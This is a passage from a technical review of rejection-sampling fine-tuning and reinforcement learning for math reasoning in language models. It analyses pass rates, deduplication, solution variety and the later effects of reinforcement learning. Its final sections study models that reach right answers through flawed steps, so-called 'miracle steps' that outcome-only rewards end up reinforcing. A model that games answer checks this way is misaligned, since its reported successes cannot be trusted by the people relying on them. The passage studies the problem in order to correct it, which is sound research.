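LLaMA-33B doesn't fit the pattern, and its shortage of distinct paths is probably only part of the reason. At 25 samples per problem, the smaller models had about 2.9 distinct paths, close to LLaMA-33B's 2.78, and still gained 2.6 to 5.0 points. Replacing LLaMA-33B's own paths with the pool gave it more than four times as many but improved its accuracy by only 2 points, leaving its total gain 3.5 points below LLaMA 2-13B's. As far as single training runs can show, LLaMA-33B was poor at sampling paths for these problems and also had less to gain from fine-tuning.

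The three largest models' average gain over SFT rose from 0.2 to 1.8 points when the pool also included LLaMA-33B's paths. LLaMA-33B gained 3.3 points, LLaMA-65B 0.4 and LLaMA 2-70B 1.6. The extra paths made no difference to the four smaller learners. Strong learners may need paths from a sampler closer to their own level, but the difference is only about two standard errors, and that ignores variation between training runs. Yuan and colleagues did not train LLaMA-65B or LLaMA 2-70B on paths sampled from those same models. They estimated that the sampling would have taken more than 4,000 GPU-hours for each model.

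New problems still helped the strong models, although more solutions to old problems no longer did. Training for three epochs on all of the human-written GSM8K training set, instead of half, raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy by 5.0 points, LLaMA-65B's by 3.7 and LLaMA 2-70B's by 2.2. These gains removed 7%, 8% and 6% of the errors each model made when trained on half the set, so the benefit of new problems shrank roughly in proportion to the errors left to correct.

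### Qwen models with and without post-training

More recent models show a similar decline even with only one reasoning path per problem. *LightReasoner* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used RFT as a baseline for a different training method. Each of five models generated one solution to every GSM8K training problem and was then trained on the correct ones it had produced. The averages below cover seven benchmarks, mostly in mathematics.

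| Model | Training problems solved | Average before | Average after | Gain | GSM8K errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 3,952 | 42.4 | 50.1 | +7.7 | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 6,029 | 50.0 | 54.5 | +4.5 | 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6,023 | 50.3 | 53.3 | +3.0 | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 7,153 | 67.7 | 67.8 | +0.1 | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | – | 73.2 | 73.6 | +0.4 | 4% |

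Each model had only one path per problem, so a drop in the number of distinct paths per problem can't explain the stronger models' smaller gains. The stronger models also had more training examples, since they solved more problems.

Model size is a poor predictor of the gain here. The two ordinary 1.5B models have the same number of parameters, but one gained 7.7 points and the other, the Instruct version, gained 0.1. That model had already gone through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which may have provided most of the improvement RFT could offer.

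Part of the untrained 1.5B model's gain probably came from a better answer format. In one test problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The base model first wrote the answer 200, then correctly calculated 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, but still gave the total as 200 instead of 260. Training on solutions that put the reasoning before the answer can fix this mistake without teaching new arithmetic.

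The prompt also affects the measured gain. The base model scored 42.5% on GSM8K with a plain question-and-answer prompt and 38.4% with a request to reason step by step, which often led it to repeat fragments of the question. The Instruct version scored 56.5% with the plain prompt and 84.8% with the request to reason. Wang and colleagues reasonably gave each model the prompt that suited it best, but the gain therefore includes learning to use a better prompt.

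For a strong model, RFT's effect on later reinforcement learning may also matter more than its immediate gain. In ByteDance's technical report *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), a reasoning model that started reinforcement learning after RFT stopped improving sooner and reached 54% on AIME, compared with 58% for a model that skipped RFT. Four points is only about one problem in a 30-problem exam, so this is modest evidence of harm. The result conflicts with that of RRV and colleagues, who found a benefit from training a much smaller model on varied solutions before reinforcement learning.

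### Gains that held up with size

Singh and colleagues concluded, contrary to the 2023 study, that gains increase with model capacity. Their iterated version of RFT improved accuracy on MATH by 5.94 points for PaLM 2-S and 6.34 for the larger PaLM 2-L. On APPS, a set of programming problems, the gains were 5.6 and 6.4 points. They noted that the larger model also started from a higher accuracy, where further improvement is usually harder.

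The increases are too small to establish an upward trend. The two models' gains differed by 0.4 points, but on 5,000 MATH test problems that difference has a standard error of about one point, even with a problem-by-problem comparison. Variation between training runs adds to the uncertainty. When Yue and Qu repeated RFT on a 7B model for geometry, one recipe scored 60.1% on easy and medium problems with one seed and 55.7% with another. On hard problems, changing the training or data seed moved accuracy by 4 to 8 points.

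The finding that gains did not shrink is better supported, and it conflicts with the LLaMA results. Singh and colleagues seem to have measured gains from the pre-trained model with worked examples in its prompt, whereas the LLaMA gains above are measured from the SFT model. This difference doesn't explain the conflict, because the LLaMA gains also fall with model strength when measured from a prompted pre-trained model. On that measure, training on self-generated paths raised LLaMA-7B by 30.7 points and LLaMA-33B by 18.9.

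Three differences in the setup are more plausible explanations:

- In the first round, PaLM 2 had only a few worked examples in its prompt and had not trained on the problems it was sampling, so it had less chance to memorise their solutions.
- The problems were harder. PaLM 2-L solved about 42% of the MATH test problems at the end, while the largest LLaMA models already solved about 60% of GSM8K after SFT.
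- The training set contained no human-written solutions. A stronger sampler could therefore add problems that a weaker one had failed to solve, and not just further paths to problems already in the set.

The last difference may matter most, since new problems kept helping even the largest LLaMA models. This also fits Singh and colleagues' distillation result, which they attribute mainly to PaLM 2-L having solved more problems.

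Singh and colleagues' later rounds partly test for memorisation, because by then the sampler had trained on its own solutions to the same problems. Accuracy on the training problems rose steadily with each round. Test accuracy on MATH improved only a little after the first round, and on APPS it fell in the second. The widening gap between training and test accuracy resembles LLaMA-33B's, but Singh and colleagues did not count distinct solutions, so it is unclear whether variety fell too.

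No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time. The simplest such experiment would sample GSM8K solutions by prompting a pre-trained LLaMA-33B instead of fine-tuning it with SFT first, and would compare training sets with and without the human-written solutions.

### Pass rates and room to learn

A model's pass rate on the training problems helps explain both sets of results. For every path that the answer check keeps, the filtered distribution $q$ is larger than the sampler's own distribution $p_S$ by the same factor, $1/P_S(x)$, where $P_S(x)$ is the pass rate. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions is therefore

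$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_S)=\sum_y q(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{q(y\mid x)}{p_S(y\mid x)}=\log\frac{1}{P_S(x)}.$$

Keeping only a model's correct answers to a problem shifts its output distribution by a KL divergence of −ln(pass rate), which is 3.0 for a problem with a 5% pass rate, 0.69 at 50% and 0.04 at 96%. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct solved 96% of the GSM8K training problems, so filtering removed little and the training data were almost the same as its ordinary output. Training on them was therefore unlikely to change the model much.

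Hard problems have the largest divergence, but they enter the training set only if at least one sample is correct. Multiplying the divergence by this chance gives a rough measure of what a problem can contribute:

$$\left[1-(1-P)^k\right]\log\frac{1}{P}.$$

With one sample per problem, problems are most useful at a pass rate of 37%. With 100 samples, they are most useful at a pass rate between 2% and 3%. The most useful problems are therefore harder when the sampling budget is larger. A strong model may gain little from 100 samples of an easy problem but a good deal from 100 samples of a hard one.

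The formula measures how far the data diverge from the sampler's usual output, and this divergence is only loosely related to accuracy on new problems. At the 2023 samplers' average pass rates, it is 0.63 for LLaMA-7B and 0.33 for LLaMA 2-13B, although the two models gained similar amounts from their own paths. It is 0.12 for LLaMA-33B, which gained nothing. Deduplication also changes the balance between correct paths, so even an easy problem can add something new if the sampler finds rare solutions.

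Experiments that group problems by difficulty also find the largest gains on problems of medium difficulty. Singh and colleagues sorted MATH questions by how often the base PaLM 2-L answered them correctly. Accuracy improved in every group, but it improved most on questions with success rates between 25% and 75%. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) studies repeated rounds of self-training on task sets with starting accuracies from 6% to 78%. Accuracy fell from round to round on tasks that were too easy, and it became unstable and sometimes collapsed on tasks that were too hard.

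For a fixed set of problems, RFT therefore adds less as the model comes close to mastering them, and training a strong model on more solutions to them helps little. The evidence doesn't support the broader claim that larger models gain less, because a larger model can still gain from problems that it solves only some of the time.

### Samplers that are too weak

A model also needs some initial ability, since RFT has nothing to train on if no sample is correct. The models in the 2023 experiments were well above this minimum because they had already gone through SFT. Pre-trained LLaMA-7B solved only 11% of the GSM8K test problems with eight worked examples in its prompt. After SFT, 53% of its samples on the training problems were correct, and it gained as much from its own reasoning paths as the stronger 7B and 13B models did.

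A bigger budget can compensate for a low pass rate in quantity, but the quality of the correct paths is a harder problem. Let $s$ be the chance that a sample reaches the right answer by sound reasoning, and $g$ the chance that an unsound solution arrives at the right answer anyway. The share of flawed paths among the correct ones is

$$f=\frac{g(1-s)}{s+g(1-s)}.$$

Suppose that $g$ is 2%. If a model reasons soundly half the time, 2% of the paths in its training set are flawed. The share is 28% for a model that reasons soundly 5% of the time, and 66% for one that does so 1% of the time. Drawing more samples leaves these shares unchanged. The share of flawed paths also rises when the answer is easier to guess. On a four-option question, where $g$ is about 25%, the model that reasons soundly 5% of the time would have 83% flawed paths.

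Studies of self-improvement often report a higher threshold, but many of them have no reference answers. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), the model judges its own solutions and is trained on the ones it rates well. The paper calls the accuracy gain from this filtering the generation–verification gap. The gap grew with pre-training compute relative to the room left for improvement, but its absolute size did not grow steadily. Small models, including Llama 2-7B and a model with 0.5 billion parameters, could not improve themselves. Some of the first-round gains came only from better answer formatting.

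Llama 2-7B was also in the 2023 RFT experiments, where it gained 5.9 points from training on its own reasoning paths. It went through SFT on human-written solutions before sampling, and a program compared its answers with the reference answers. A model that is too weak to judge its own work can therefore still benefit from RFT.

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also attributes the failure of small models partly to difficulty checking their own solutions. When Gemma 3-1B revised its solutions using its own feedback, it often made correct ones incorrect. Models with 12 billion parameters or more came closer to the results of training with reference answers. A 4B model fell in between on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. Training itself without reference answers, it improved on puzzles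 with two or three characters but could not progress to puzzles with six to eight. Other researchers have reported self-improvement in models as small as 1.5B, so the threshold probably depends on the task and the model family as well as on size.

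## What training on several paths does to a model

Fine-tuning on several correct paths per problem can make a model more accurate, and can also change how often it uses each solution. Those frequencies depend on the training set, because cross-entropy training pulls the model towards the frequencies in its data.

### Deduplication as a change of target

Suppose that 100 samples for a problem include 53 correct paths: 40 of one kind, 10 of another and 3 of a third. Let $n_i$ be the number of paths of kind $i$ in the training set and $\pi_i$ the learner's probability of writing that kind. Leaving aside differences in wording, the loss for this problem is $-\sum_i n_i \log \pi_i$, which is lowest at

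$$\pi_i = \frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j}.$$

The table compares the sampler's own probabilities with the targets that each kind of training set gives the learner.

| Kind of path | Sampler | Target with duplicates | Target after deduplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 40% | 75% | 33% |
| Less common | 10% | 19% | 33% |
| Rare | 3% | 6% | 33% |
| Wrong answer | 47% | 0% | 0% |

With duplicates, the probability of every correct kind of path grows by the same factor, 1.9, so training removes the sampler's errors but preserves the relative frequencies of its correct paths. Deduplication makes those frequencies more even. It raises the target probability of the rare kind elevenfold and lowers that of the common kind below the sampler's 40%. The overall change is larger, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the sampler of 1.14, compared with 0.63 when the duplicates stay in.

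The 2023 experiments also kept the human-written solution in the training set. If that solution was of the common kind, the deduplicated targets would be 50%, 25% and 25%.

The model won't match these targets exactly, because it fits thousands of problems with the same parameters and three epochs are too few to match the frequencies for each one. Only general tendencies can carry over to new problems, such as how likely it is to do a calculation in one line.

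Duplicates also give easily solved problems more weight. Deng and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct almost always solved about 40% of the DeepMath problems, so these problems would supply more than half of its correct paths.

Removing duplicates changes the training target a lot, but it made little difference to accuracy in Yuan and colleagues' 2023 experiments. This may be because they measured accuracy with greedy decoding, whose output can stay the same even when the probabilities of the alternatives change a lot. Majority voting over many samples would be a more sensitive test, but they don't report voting results for the models trained with duplicates.

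### Variety in the model's own answers

Yuan and colleagues checked whether training on varied paths leads to varied solutions. They tested the 7B and 13B versions of LLaMA and LLaMA 2 after SFT, after training on their own paths, and after training on the four-model pool. Each model wrote 100 solutions to every GSM8K test question at a temperature of 0.7. For each question, the team counted the different lists of equations among the solutions with the right answer.

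The models trained on the pool produced more than ten different lists for more questions than the other models did. Models trained with SFT more often produced only one list for a question, and they rarely produced more than eight. Yuan and colleagues concluded that training on varied paths helps a model find varied reasoning.

The count could have risen without the model learning new methods. LLaMA-7B was much more accurate after training on the pool, so its 100 samples probably contained about a third more correct solutions. If the number of distinct equation lists grows at the rate measured on the training problems, the extra correct solutions alone would add about 13% to the count. The equation-list rule also counts reorderings as different, so a model can raise the count by learning to swap the terms of a sum.

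Some of the lists will also come from bad reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) calls a solution a "false positive" if it reaches the right answer by a flawed path. A count based on final answers includes these solutions.

LLaMA-7B's majority-vote accuracy over 100 samples rose from 48.7% after SFT to 61.8% after training on the pool. The table shows how many points higher majority-vote accuracy was than greedy accuracy, which helps to show where such improvements came from.

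| Model | After SFT | After own paths | After the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 12.8 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
| LLaMA 2-7B | 13.8 | 11.2 | 15.3 |
| LLaMA-13B | 12.2 | 10.8 | 14.1 |
| LLaMA 2-13B | 11.7 | 10.6 | 13.7 |

Training on their own paths narrowed the gap between greedy decoding and voting for all four models. Part of the gain was therefore that the models learned to give greedily the answers they could already reach by voting. Training on the pool produced a wider gap than training on the models' own paths in every case, which fits the idea that the pool broadened the range of useful solutions. Most of the individual differences are small enough to be noise, but their direction is consistent.

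Voting accuracy can improve a lot without the model learning any new reasoning. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 20% of its samples and one particular wrong answer in 30%, so the vote goes to the wrong answer. If training changes these shares to 35% and 20%, the vote goes to the right answer, although the model could already solve the problem. Pass@100 would be more informative because it would reveal problems that went from no correct samples to at least one, but Yuan and colleagues do not report it.

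Greedy accuracy can rise without any improvement in majority-vote accuracy. After LLaMA-33B was trained on the pool that included its own paths, its greedy accuracy rose from 54.6% to 57.9%, while its majority-vote accuracy fell from 72.6% to 71.3%. The decrease is within sampling error, but there is no sign that the model could solve more problems than before.

RRV and colleagues, who prompted a model with George Pólya's problem-solving approaches, suggest that these approaches probably already exist in the pre-training data and that fine-tuning brings them out. The results from their second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fit this view. Its average pass@64 on four competition benchmarks was 51.4% before training on its own varied solutions and between 47.8% and 50.5% afterwards. They suspect that this stronger model already reasoned in varied ways.

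When a model trains on its own paths, a wider range of reasoning it already knew explains the results at least as well as new reasoning does. The pooled paths are different for a weak learner like LLaMA-7B, which trained on paths from three better models. Some of those paths may have used steps that LLaMA-7B would almost never have written itself.

### Solutions that are easy to fit

Self-generated solutions may also help for a reason unrelated to variety. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems in the style of GSM8K and MATH, with one solution each. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B on this data, drew 100 samples per problem from the fine-tuned model, and kept up to four varied correct paths for each problem. Training the original model on those paths worked about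 as well as doubling the number of synthetic problems.

They then cut the set to one self-generated path per problem, so that it matched the teachers' set in size and questions. Training on this set still gave accuracy more than 1% higher than training on the teachers' solutions. Variety within a problem can't explain that advantage, because each problem had only one path.

Setlur and colleagues' explanation is that self-generated solutions are easier for the pre-trained model to fit. They found that these solutions were more probable under the pre-trained model than the other set. Earlier research had found that models tend to memorise examples that are hard to fit, and so learn less from them that applies to new problems.

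A result from the 2023 scan fits this account. With one sample per problem, most of the correct paths repeated the equations of the human-written solution, yet average accuracy was 1.3 points above SFT. Those paths added little variety in method, but they added solutions in the model's own wording. The gain is small, and the longer training could also have contributed to it.

### Branch points and later reinforcement learning

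RRV and colleagues propose a more specific benefit, which arises only if reinforcement learning follows the fine-tuning. Two solutions to the same problem may start with the same words and then diverge, one working backward from the goal and the other drawing a diagram. Where they diverge, a model trained on only one solution puts nearly all its probability on that solution's next token, while a model trained on both keeps some probability on each solution's next token.

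Reinforcement learning with policy gradients samples a token $y$ and changes its probability according to how well the whole attempt turned out. Let $\eta$ be the learning rate and $A$ the advantage, which is positive for a better attempt than usual and negative for a worse one. To a first approximation, one update changes the token's probability $\pi_y$ by

$$\Delta\pi_y \approx \eta A\,\pi_y\Bigl[(1-\pi_y)^2+\sum_{j\neq y}\pi_j^2\Bigr].$$

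RRV and colleagues' theorem applies this to two cases. If one token has almost all the probability and only $\varepsilon$ remains for the rest, the change is about $\eta A\varepsilon^2$. If $N$ tokens share the probability equally, it is

$$\eta A\,\frac{1}{N}\Bigl(1-\frac{1}{N}\Bigr).$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, the first expression gives $0.0001\,\eta A$. Two equally likely tokens give $0.25\,\eta A$, four give $0.19\,\eta A$ and sixteen give $0.06\,\eta A$. An update at the branch point therefore hardly changes a model that is already certain there. It changes a model with a few open options much more. With many options the change is smaller than with a few, which may keep the model from settling on one approach too early.

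A failed attempt also has a different effect. Suppose four tokens each have a probability of 25% and $\eta A$ is −0.1. The sampled token falls to about 23.1%, and each of the other three rises to about 25.6%. The lost probability goes almost entirely to the other approaches the model has learned, rather than to the thousands of unsuitable tokens in its vocabulary.

The same formula connects this argument to deduplication. Suppose each of the three kinds of path from the earlier example began with its own token. A model trained on the targets with duplicates would get an update of $0.07\,\eta A$ when it sampled the common kind. A model trained on the flat targets after deduplication would get $0.22\,\eta A$, about three times as much.

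The theorem is an idealisation. It assumes that the $N$ options are equally probable, which RRV and colleagues acknowledge need not be true. It also treats the model's raw scores for each token as if training could adjust them directly, when every update changes parameters that affect all other contexts. Finally, it gives the size of an update but not whether the update improves the model, and a tiny update is no loss if the token was the right one.

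The one-token case also covers only what happens when the model samples its most likely token. If that token has a probability of 99% and the model samples the 1% alternative, the update is about $0.02\,\eta A$, roughly a hundred times larger than for the most likely token. A confident model can therefore still learn from an alternative, but it samples one only 1% of the time. In practice, training on several paths may help mainly by making the model sample alternatives more often.

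RRV and colleagues expected reinforcement learning to produce solutions that combine several approaches. To test this, they used GPT-4o-mini to identify the approaches in one solution to each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems. The model trained on 16 approaches used more than one approach in 7 solutions (23.3%) before reinforcement learning and in 17 (56.7%) afterwards, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

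Using more approaches doesn't necessarily lead to a better solution. In one printed example, the task is to find the probability that a randomly coloured octagon can be rotated so that every blue vertex lands where a red one was. After reinforcement learning, the model restates the goal, divides the problem into steps and considers a simpler analogy. It then counts 70 suitable colourings, which is too few because all 93 colourings with at most three blue vertices qualify. The solution is also much longer than the one it wrote before reinforcement learning, and longer solutions give the judge more text in which to find a second approach.

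### Repeated rounds on correct answers

Variety can also shrink over many rounds of training on correct answers. Xiong and colleagues compared GRPO with RAFT++, a version of iterated RFT that limits the size of each update. Both methods drew four samples per problem in each round. They tracked the models' entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

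Entropy fell much faster with RAFT++ than with GRPO for both a Qwen and a Llama model. RAFT++ also learned faster at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 rounds and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to low entropy, which makes the model less likely to try different reasoning paths. When they relaxed the upper limit on updates for the Llama model, entropy became more stable and performance late in training improved.

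The contrast with the 2023 results probably has to do with how the data were collected. In the example with 40, 10 and 3 correct samples, four correct samples would miss the rare kind 79% of the time. Training on those four would make the model even less likely to write the rare kind in the next round. When the rare kind does appear, training makes it more likely, and on average these gains balance the losses. But once a kind disappears, it can't be sampled again, so repeated sampling tends to reduce variety.

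Yuan and colleagues' procedure works against this in three ways. It draws a hundred samples, which would miss the rare kind only 5% of the time. Deduplication then gives the rare kind as much weight as the common one. The procedure also runs for only one round, which starts from the pre-trained model.

Entropy falls when a model uses fewer correct methods, but it also falls when the model stops making varied mistakes, which is an improvement. Xiong and colleagues did not count distinct correct paths, so it is unclear how much of the decline was a loss of useful variety.

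### Faulty steps behind right answers

Sampling more also collects more paths that reach the right answer by luck. In the German-class problem described earlier, one flawed path subtracts a fourth of the whole class instead of a fourth of the newcomers and does not subtract 2 students who left. The two mistakes cancel only because the class had 8 students before 8 more joined. If it had started with 12, the right number at that point would be 16 and the flawed method would give 15.

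Setlur and colleagues call the general problem causal confusion, a term from research on imitation learning. Training raises the probability of each step given the steps before it. If an irrelevant or wrong step comes before a valid one, the model can learn to associate the two even though the valid step doesn't depend on the earlier one. On a new problem, the model may then write the bad step and fail to recover.

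They suspected that this was why adding more solutions eventually stopped helping. When they kept the number of problems fixed at about 8,000 or 16,000 and increased the number of self-generated correct paths from 10,000 to 50,000, accuracy levelled off, and on GSM8K it fell.

To test the explanation, they collected steps after which the fine-tuned model usually reached a wrong answer, and inserted them into correct paths without changing the final answers. A model trained on these paths did worse than the SFT model that had generated the paths, and it often wrote more steps of this kind.

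This is good evidence that bad steps can do harm, but weaker evidence that they caused the decline. Setlur and colleagues chose the inserted steps because they were harmful, whereas a natural mistake may be as mild as a wrong unit. Extra paths to the same problems may also have stopped helping because they were repetitive. The 2023 pool had nearly 13 distinct paths per problem, more than twice as many as Setlur and colleagues' largest set. All four smaller LLaMA models did better when trained on it than on their own paths.

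Setlur and colleagues also used wrong answers to correct the problem. They found the step where a failed attempt went wrong and trained the model to prefer a correct solution over the attempt up to that step. This improved the model as much as using eight times the synthetic data, compared with twice the data for RFT.

Later work suggests that flawed paths are common even in stronger models. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sampled solutions to competition-style problems from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B. Qwen3-32B classified 20% to 40% of the solutions with right answers as flawed. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts the flaws of a Qwen3-4B model trained on final answers into six types. In one, the "miracle step", the model reaches a crucial result or the answer without the necessary reasoning.

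The 20% to 40% figure depends on which model is the judge. Ding and colleagues tested various models as judges and found many too strict, flagging trivial issues such as unsimplified fractions, so some of the flaws counted may be harmless.

Flaws were most common on the problems that a model seldom solved. As the sampling budget grows, deduplication and caps limit how many paths easy problems add, while hard problems keep adding them. This can raise the share of flawed paths in the whole training set, even though the share for any one problem doesn't change.

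For example, suppose that unsound reasoning reaches the right answer 2% of the time. The model reasons soundly half the time on an easy problem and 1% of the time on a hard one, and the training set includes at most four correct paths from each. With 4 samples per problem, about 6% of the paths in the training set are flawed on average. With 100 samples, 28% are flawed, because two fifths of the paths now come from the hard problem and most of those reached the right answer through unsound reasoning.

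Ding and colleagues also followed Qwen2.5-Math-7B through reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers. The model solved more problems as training went on, but around 30% of its right answers still came from flawed solutions. When they treated flawed solutions as failures, the model learned more slowly at first and then did clearly better on AIME 2024. They concluded that flawed solutions help a model early on, when it can't yet produce sound ones, and hold it back later.

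Their final method therefore scores a sound solution 1, a right answer with flawed reasoning 0, and a wrong answer −1. GRPO compares each score with the average for the same problem, so training reinforces flawed solutions while most attempts fail and 0 is above average, then discourages them once most attempts succeed and 0 is below average. The method lowered the share of flawed solutions and improved results on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and a set of graduate-level science questions.

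These experiments used reinforcement learning, in which the model can abandon a flawed solution once it finds a better one. RFT trains on a fixed set, so a flawed path stays in it for every epoch. However, Bansal and colleagues found that models trained on a weaker sampler's data made no more reasoning errors than others, although slightly more of that data was flawed.

A direct test for RFT would train one model on all the paths that reach a correct answer and another on an equal number whose steps had also passed a check. A third version worth trying would remove flawed paths only from problems that also have sound ones. The hardest problems may have only flawed paths, and Ding and colleagues' early-stage results suggest that training on these can be better than having no path for them.
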